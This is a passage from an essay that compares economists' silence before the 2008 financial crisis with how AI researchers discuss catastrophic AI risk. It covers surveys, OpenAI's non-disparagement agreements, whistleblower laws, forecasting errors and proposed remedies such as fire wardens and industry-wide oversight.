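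Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They answered in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, when few researchers said such things openly, so some may have been keeping their concerns to themselves. But because the statement said only "plausibly", a researcher could have agreed with it while thinking the chance was too small to be worth announcing.

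The closest thing to a follow-up to the 2022 exercise is a question on the LEAP panel, though it concerned the speed of progress rather than fear. It asked members to predict what other members would eventually say. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that such answers differ from ordinary forecasts. A repeat of the 2022 exercise would have to ask each researcher two separate questions, one about the danger and one about colleagues' answers.

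*Pacing the Frontier* may have partly served as the kind of fire alarm that Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 AI would not have. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. If employees had each thought they were alone, more than a thousand signatures should have encouraged them, and the blunter warnings came about two months later. But the resignation at Anthropic came in between, so the timing is weak evidence that the signatures led to the warnings.

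### Contracts and employers

Employees of AI companies may also keep quiet for reasons other than fear of looking foolish. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he did so to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. Nobody had forbidden him to speak, but he seems to have censored himself because he felt that a senior employee should not embarrass his employer.

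In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred anyone who signed from mentioning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company removed the terms and released former employees from them.

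The agreements that restricted former employees from criticizing OpenAI are the clearest evidence of silence in the AI case, because they are documents rather than later recollections. Outsiders could not tell a former employee who had signed from one who had no complaints. But the agreements don't show how many people had something alarming to say, and they restricted criticism of OpenAI rather than opinions about AI in general. The pressure to stay silent was financial and legal, so this was not reputational herding.

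Employees still feared their employers after the agreements ended. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Two years later, more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which was much safer to sign. It criticised no company and directed its request to the government, and employees take little risk in signing something their own chief scientist has signed.

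Some insiders now have legal protection. A California law that took effect in January 2026, SB 53, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports. The European Union scheduled protection for people who report breaches of its AI Act to begin in August 2026.

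California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may not qualify. It protects reports to officials and managers, but not to newspapers. An employee can therefore post on X without trouble that she sees a 10 percent chance of extinction, yet still be unable to publicly describe the test result that frightened her. Without that evidence, outsiders find it hard to tell whether her fear is well founded or a gut feeling.

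Company secrets can't explain the calm of most AI researchers, because most don't work at these companies. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations.

### How wrong the forecasts of progress were

Experts may also have been calm because they expected AI to improve slowly. In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

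Some forecasts were far too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most members of the LEAP panel, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours, but it reached that level in April.

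The worst forecast came from an anonymous survey in which AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, but Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Respondents could have answered 2030 without risking ridicule, so fear for their reputations is a poor explanation. Herding could be blamed only if researchers' confidential forecasts were shown to be faster than their public ones. These researchers seem to have been sincerely wrong, perhaps because few had followed how quickly AI was improving at mathematics.

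Todd scored forecasts he found relevant, and he has long argued that advanced AI could arrive soon, so someone else might have picked different ones. But most of the forecasts gave a specific number and date, and they were wrong in the same direction.

An expert who underestimates the speed of AI progress can sound as calm as one who is concealing her fears. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. Suppose an expert accepts those figures, considers only these two scenarios, and gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance. Her overall estimate is then 1.8 percent. If she learns that AI is moving faster than she thought and raises the chance of rapid progress to 70 percent, her overall estimate more than doubles to 3.8 percent, even though she was honest both times.

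Someone who expects fast progress in AI doesn't necessarily fear it. An optimist may think powerful AI will arrive in three years and cure cancer, while a pessimist may expect it in thirty and dread it. Todd's scores measure how well people predicted AI's abilities, not whether they were right about the danger or candid about it.

On the speed of progress, AI company leaders scored closer to the truth than forecasters with nothing to sell. This counts against the common habit of discounting what these leaders say because they profit from excitement. They may have been boasting, but they could also see unreleased models.

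### Economists who study AI

Todd found one subject, AI's economic effects, on which most forecasters had been right so far. They expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Economists study these effects more than any other part of the debate about AI, and they disagree about them openly. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, while other economists expect it to transform growth.

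Economists pay less attention to catastrophe, though the topic is not forbidden. In 2024, Charles Jones of Stanford published a model of how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. Jones and Acemoglu are senior enough to write what they like, but a young economist might worry that a paper on extinction would look odd to a hiring committee. There is no good evidence on whether such worries keep economists quiet, because LEAP's headline medians pool economists with computer scientists and other experts. Most economists who write about AI and never mention catastrophe probably focus on jobs and output because they know how to measure them.

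## What carries over from 2008 to AI, and what does not

Few writers have compared economists' record before 2008 with what experts now say about AI, and most of those who mention both are writing about the stock market rather than silence. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column by Duncan Weldon, mentions the extinction warnings of September 2026 but is mostly about overpriced shares and the roughly $800 billion that the largest data-centre companies looked set to invest that year. Economists are used to discussing stock market crashes, so their willingness to discuss one is weak evidence of whether they would speak up about a less familiar danger.

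Charles Ferguson, who directed *Inside Job*, makes the most direct comparison. In *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It* (2026), he argues that economists expect gradual gains from AI and dismiss extreme outcomes, good or bad, because they see the economy as a set of smoothly adjusting markets. He thinks this should worry people because the same profession said that deregulation could not cause a financial crisis. He also blames industry money. In 2004, he writes, Goldman Sachs persuaded the dean of Columbia Business School to write an article with the bank's chief economist arguing that unregulated derivatives made the financial system safer.

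The economists Ferguson describes are overconfident, not afraid. They see themselves as "the adults in the room", so on his account they have no hidden doubts. He says other disciplines, such as law and psychology, do better on AI, but offers no evidence. He also discloses investments in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, which give him a reason to want people to take AI seriously.

Joel Becker (joelbkr) works at METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do. In *Economists, mobilize*, he describes something closer to reputational herding. He recalls his family laughing at him when he arrived at Heathrow in March 2020 in gloves and a mask, and he finds talking to economists about AI uncannily similar. A colleague of his puts the chance that AI will outperform people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years at more than 10 percent, and wants economists to treat this as urgently as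 a world war. Becker says he knows tenured professors at top departments who "privately agree". He urges them to start a "preference cascade", in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next, and thinks speaking up is worth being taken for a crank.

Becker's account resembles Shiller's report about his friends and has the same weaknesses. Becker does not say how many professors he means, and they agree with him about the speed and importance of AI, but not necessarily about a catastrophe. They have tenure, so they cannot be keeping quiet for fear of losing their jobs. They may fear ridicule, or they may not think AI is their subject.

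### Grace's criticism of the fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued that people would wait for a signal that made it respectable to worry about AI, and that none would come. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021), who helped run AI Impacts' surveys, accepted that embarrassment probably makes people less cautious, but she doubted that they need such a signal to overcome it.

Even real fire alarms often fail to get people moving. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks that when alarms do work, it is mostly for reasons other than common knowledge. They wake people up, they make an unbearable noise, or people leave because somebody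 in authority would be annoyed if they stayed. An alarm also gives a cautious person a reason for leaving that she can cite instead of her own fear.

Without an alarm, people usually become concerned gradually. One person asks whether anyone else smells something, another goes to look, and each sign of concern makes the next less awkward. Grace thought public concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering had grown this way, starting with a few worried scientists and without one decisive moment.

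Events since 2021 fit Grace's account fairly well, with a one-sentence statement in 2023, a longer one in July 2026 and much blunter warnings that September. But Yudkowsky mainly feared that people would act too late, which could still happen after a gradual build-up of concern. Grace herself suspected that this would happen with AI.

Her account fits 2008 less well. Borio, White and Rajan had all spoken up by 2005, which should have made it easier for others to do so, yet few joined them before the money markets seized up. Perhaps people become more concerned only if the evidence seems to be getting worse. Until 2006, rising house prices made the pessimists seem wrong.

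Grace also questioned whether the students in the original experiment were hiding fear. Those who stayed said they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. Several thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Students in groups were also slower to notice the smoke. Half of those alone noticed it within five seconds, but the first person in a group typically took twenty. Being with others seems to have affected what the students noticed and believed, as well as what they were willing to do. If economists reacted the same way, many would have had no private alarm to confess later. But Grace did not entirely trust the students' explanations, because someone who did not want to look scared might well come up with an explanation like steam.

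Grace calls people "groupstruck" when being watched holds them back for any reason. Wearing a cape in public, for example, feels awkward even though nobody would take it as a sign of fear. An economist might likewise avoid dissent because she dislikes attention, even if she doesn't expect anyone to think her incompetent. Grace also points out that the group may be right, since people on their own may worry too much.

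### Where the two cases are alike

Before 2008, many people took a long quiet period as evidence that finance was safe. World Finance quotes Greenspan's 2008 testimony that the data in banks' risk models generally covered only two decades, "a period of euphoria". The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence of safety, because people are worried about systems more capable than those used up to now. However, few unworried AI researchers seem to rely on this argument. In Field's survey, they tended to think that people could always turn AI off, or that human-level AI was a long way away.

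Optimism may be a bad sign in finance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a study from Harvard and Copenhagen Business School that found the most bullish forecasts came when the risk of a crash was highest. A plausible reason is that optimistic lenders lend more. An AI company that is sure of its model might similarly test it less, but nobody can check whether optimism precedes AI catastrophes because there have not been any.

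Besley and Hennessy blamed the crisis mainly on the fact that nobody was watching the whole system. Mendonca and Baily, writing for interest.co.nz, see a similar problem in AI, where a few closely connected companies dominate the industry. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adds that inspecting one model at a time is a different task from managing a danger that is building up across several companies.

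The comparison with 2008 is close for some dangers. If thousands of firms build products on the same model, one flaw could make all of them fail on the same day, much as many banks lost money on the same securities. The comparison is looser for the danger that people will lose control of a single very capable system. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) quotes a definition of systemic risk as successive losses "along a chain of institutions or markets", but one company's model might do great harm without any such chain. In that case, a good inspector at the company could catch the problem, whereas an inspector at one bank in 2006 would have seen only a small part of the danger to the financial system.

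**Deference to insiders.** IMF economists deferred to the big central banks partly because those banks had better data. AI companies have a similar advantage because they can study unreleased models, and their leaders have predicted technical progress better than most outsiders. But people can know a product well without knowing how it will affect the world. The managers who sold mortgage securities had excellent information about the loans and still bought second homes, which suggests they didn't expect house prices to collapse. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that the leading AI companies "don't really know what they're building exactly", and that economists don't know how to model it.

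Companies may also choose which of their findings to publish. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* relays a *Wired* report in which four unnamed sources said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He later joined METR and is the colleague whose estimate Becker quotes. If the sources are right, OpenAI held back research for commercial reasons, which is closer to the IMF softening its reports for powerful governments than to reputational herding.

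Trusting the safety researchers at AI companies today, though, will probably make someone more worried about catastrophic risk, whereas trusting the insiders in 2006 would have made them calmer.

**Rewards for narrow work.** Becker complains that economists write careful studies of "yesterday's AI" and neglect bigger questions, such as how soon AI might greatly speed up AI research. Akerlof and Rajan made much the same complaint about economics before 2008. Publishing delays matter more for AI. Gallin's paper on house prices took four years to appear, and a study of AI that took as long would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

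Narrow studies can also reveal trouble that broad statistics hide. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a project by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford that follows 4.6 million workers. It shows that employment is shrinking by more than 4 percent a year among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI, while the labour market as a whole looks calm. But the measurements are disputed. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure to AI and found that they disagreed most about the jobs people consider most at risk. Economists before 2008 would have benefited from more studies of this kind on how investment banks borrowed overnight.

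**Money from the industry.** *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Large technology companies funded about 10 percent of those published between 2018 and 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51 percent. Both figures are minimums because they count only acknowledged funding. Financial ties between researchers and companies are more common than direct funding. An earlier study cited in the paper found that 59 percent of leading-journal papers on AI's ethical and social effects had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company.

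That is a lot, though less than the 15 of 19 prominent financial economists who had ties to finance. The counts don't show that money changed anybody's conclusions in either field. A funder can also influence research by choosing the topics. OpenAI supports outside economists who study AI's effects through a programme called the Exchange, and lists "fit with Exchange priorities" among its criteria for grants. It is hard to tell which way AI money biases opinion about catastrophe, because the companies employ both people who play down the danger and people who warn about it.

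### Where they differ

Economists had many earlier financial crises to learn from, and Borio and Lowe could test their warning indicator on 15 banking crises. AI forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to test their methods on. This makes economists' calm in 2006 harder to excuse than an AI researcher's calm now. It also weakens the alarming forecasts, because nobody can check whether AI catastrophes given a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. The contrast is only partial, because American lenders had no recent domestic example of a nationwide fall in house prices, though they could have looked at Japan or the 1930s.

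Many of the people who warn about AI also build it, whereas Rajan did not sell mortgage securities. Their warnings have some credibility because they know the technology and are criticising their own product. But saying that a product could end the world also makes it sound powerful, and Weldon notes that cynics can see why AI companies might want to talk up their technology before selling shares to the public. Warnings are more convincing when the people making them give something up. Tech Brew (2026) describes two employees who objected publicly as they left AI companies that February, one of whom planned to study poetry. The other, Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI, was objecting to advertisements in ChatGPT, so not every such resignation is a warning of catastrophe.

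On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists also issued a public warning about AI. "We Must Act Now" says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed it. Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatories, now including technologists and former officials, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, also signed, according to 潘's *AI带来的最大风险，200位AI专家及经济学家联名警告* (2026).

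The economists' statement weakens Ferguson's complaint, made five months earlier, that their profession dismisses extreme scenarios. But it warns of job losses, not extinction, and says only what "may" or "could" happen. Daron Acemoglu, who expects small productivity gains from AI, could sign it alongside people who expect enormous ones. Signing such a broad statement alongside distinguished colleagues takes much less courage than Rajan needed in 2005. Still, the statement will make it hard for governments that do nothing about AI to claim they weren't warned.

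A warning about finance can also cause the crisis it predicts, as a column in the NZ Herald points out, so officials had a public-spirited reason to keep quiet. Calling an AI model dangerous does not make it dangerous, but it might frighten investors. Goldman Sachs expected AI investment to reach 1.8 percent of American GDP in 2026, so an official could worry that a warning about AI would cause an ordinary recession.

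Finally, nobody has agreed on a date after which the warnings about AI would count as wrong. Suppose one expert sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade and another sees 1 percent. If an observer trusts them equally at the start and the decade passes without catastrophe, she should still give the pessimist a 48 percent chance of having been right. Rajan's warning had the same problem, but economists also made yearly forecasts that anybody could check.

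This has mixed effects on an expert's willingness to speak. Someone who warns about AI is unlikely to look foolish next year. But if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to credit her for being right. In the example of Ann and Ben, conforming was worth 0.23 to Ben's reputation on average. If people can judge him only when there is no catastrophe, his reputation is 0.65 if he conformed and 0.13 if he raised a false alarm, so conforming is worth 0.52. The pressure to stay quiet should therefore be greatest for the worst dangers, although it should be weaker now that many respected people have already spoken.

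### What silence tells an outsider

Suppose an outsider initially sees a 20 percent chance that experts have grounds for alarm. Suppose also that experts without grounds stay silent 95 percent of the time and raise a false alarm the other 5 percent. Out of 1,000 such situations, experts would have grounds for alarm in 200. They would have none in the other 800, and would stay silent in 760 of those.

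If experts with grounds stay silent only 10 percent of the time, they account for 20 of the 780 silent cases, so the chance that there are grounds when experts are silent is about 3 percent. If herding makes them stay silent 60 percent of the time, they account for 120 of 880 silent cases, and silence lowers the chance only from 20 percent to about 14 percent.

| How often experts with grounds stay silent | Chance of grounds after silence | Chance of grounds after a warning |
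| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 3 percent | 82 percent |
| 60 percent | 14 percent | 67 percent |
| 95 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent |

Herding makes silence weaker evidence of safety, but it does not make it evidence of danger. If experts with grounds for alarm are as quiet as those without, silence leaves the outsider's estimate at the 20 percent she started with. AI researchers' saying little therefore does not show that they are frightened. Silence would raise the estimate above 20 percent only if experts with grounds for alarm were quieter than the rest. That could happen if a company's secrecy rules applied only to people who had seen alarming test results, but outsiders would need evidence of such rules before assuming it.

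The number of silent experts matters only if they decide separately whether to speak. With the 60 percent figure, the silence of ten independent experts would cut the chance that there are grounds for alarm to about a quarter of 1 percent. If all ten follow the first, the chance stays at 14 percent. Outsiders before 2008 could easily have made the mistake of counting every silent economist as separate evidence.

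Outsiders now hear many warnings about AI, so they also need to ask how often people warn without grounds. Suppose that experts with grounds for a warning give one 90 percent of the time, but that attention and money raise the rate among experts without grounds from 5 percent to 30. The chance that a warning is well founded then falls from 82 percent to 43. A warning from someone who profits from it is much weaker evidence, but it should still make the outsider more worried.

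### Which remedies transfer

Anonymous surveys are the easiest remedy to copy, and AI Impacts' survey of researchers is an existing example. If anonymity cut the share of worried experts who stay silent from 60 percent to 10, a calm result would be much more reassuring. Grace points out that a survey also helps people who are embarrassed to say that AI frightens them, because they can cite the median researcher's view instead. But many AI researchers seem not to have studied the danger, so paying some of them to study it for a few months and then surveying them again would be more useful.

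Protecting people who dissent is harder. California's whistleblower law, SB 53, would have done little for somebody like Cunningham, because an unpublished study of job losses is not a report of a catastrophe. Even when a law stops a company from firing an employee for a warning, managers may still ignore the warning. People at the IMF did raise objections before 2008, and those objections had no effect.

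Grace's suggestion of a "fire warden" deals with that problem more directly. An AI company would give someone the authority to halt a project, under rules written well before anyone was worried about it. Neither the people who wrote the rules nor the person who applied them would look frightened. But the warden would need real independence, which the bank risk managers Rajan met in 2007 seem to have lacked.

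The European Union's AI Office comes closer than any other existing body to monitoring AI as a whole. It oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangers. But it has authority only over the European market, and the Act mostly places duties on the makers of individual models, which leaves the gap that Mehta describes.

Mehta proposes an early-warning system for the whole industry, modelled on the rules adopted after 2008 that require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital to absorb losses. A company whose AI was becoming more capable would automatically have to strengthen its safeguards, as measured by, for example, hours of adversarial testing and a score for how reliably the model behaves as intended. An automatic response is sensible because it would not depend on a regulator having the courage to sound an alarm. But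 the system depends on the score being right, and nobody knows what score would show that a very capable AI is safe, whereas supervisors can compare a bank's capital with losses in past crises. Banks before 2008 also relied on a measure of safety, the AAA rating, which failed in the crisis.

A watchdog also needs someone to listen to it. The Bank for International Settlements was already studying the whole financial system in 2003, but central banks largely carried on as before. An AI watchdog would probably be more effective if governments had to reply publicly to its warnings within a fixed time. They could still disagree, but they would have to give their reasons, as Kohn did with Rajan, so that others could check them.
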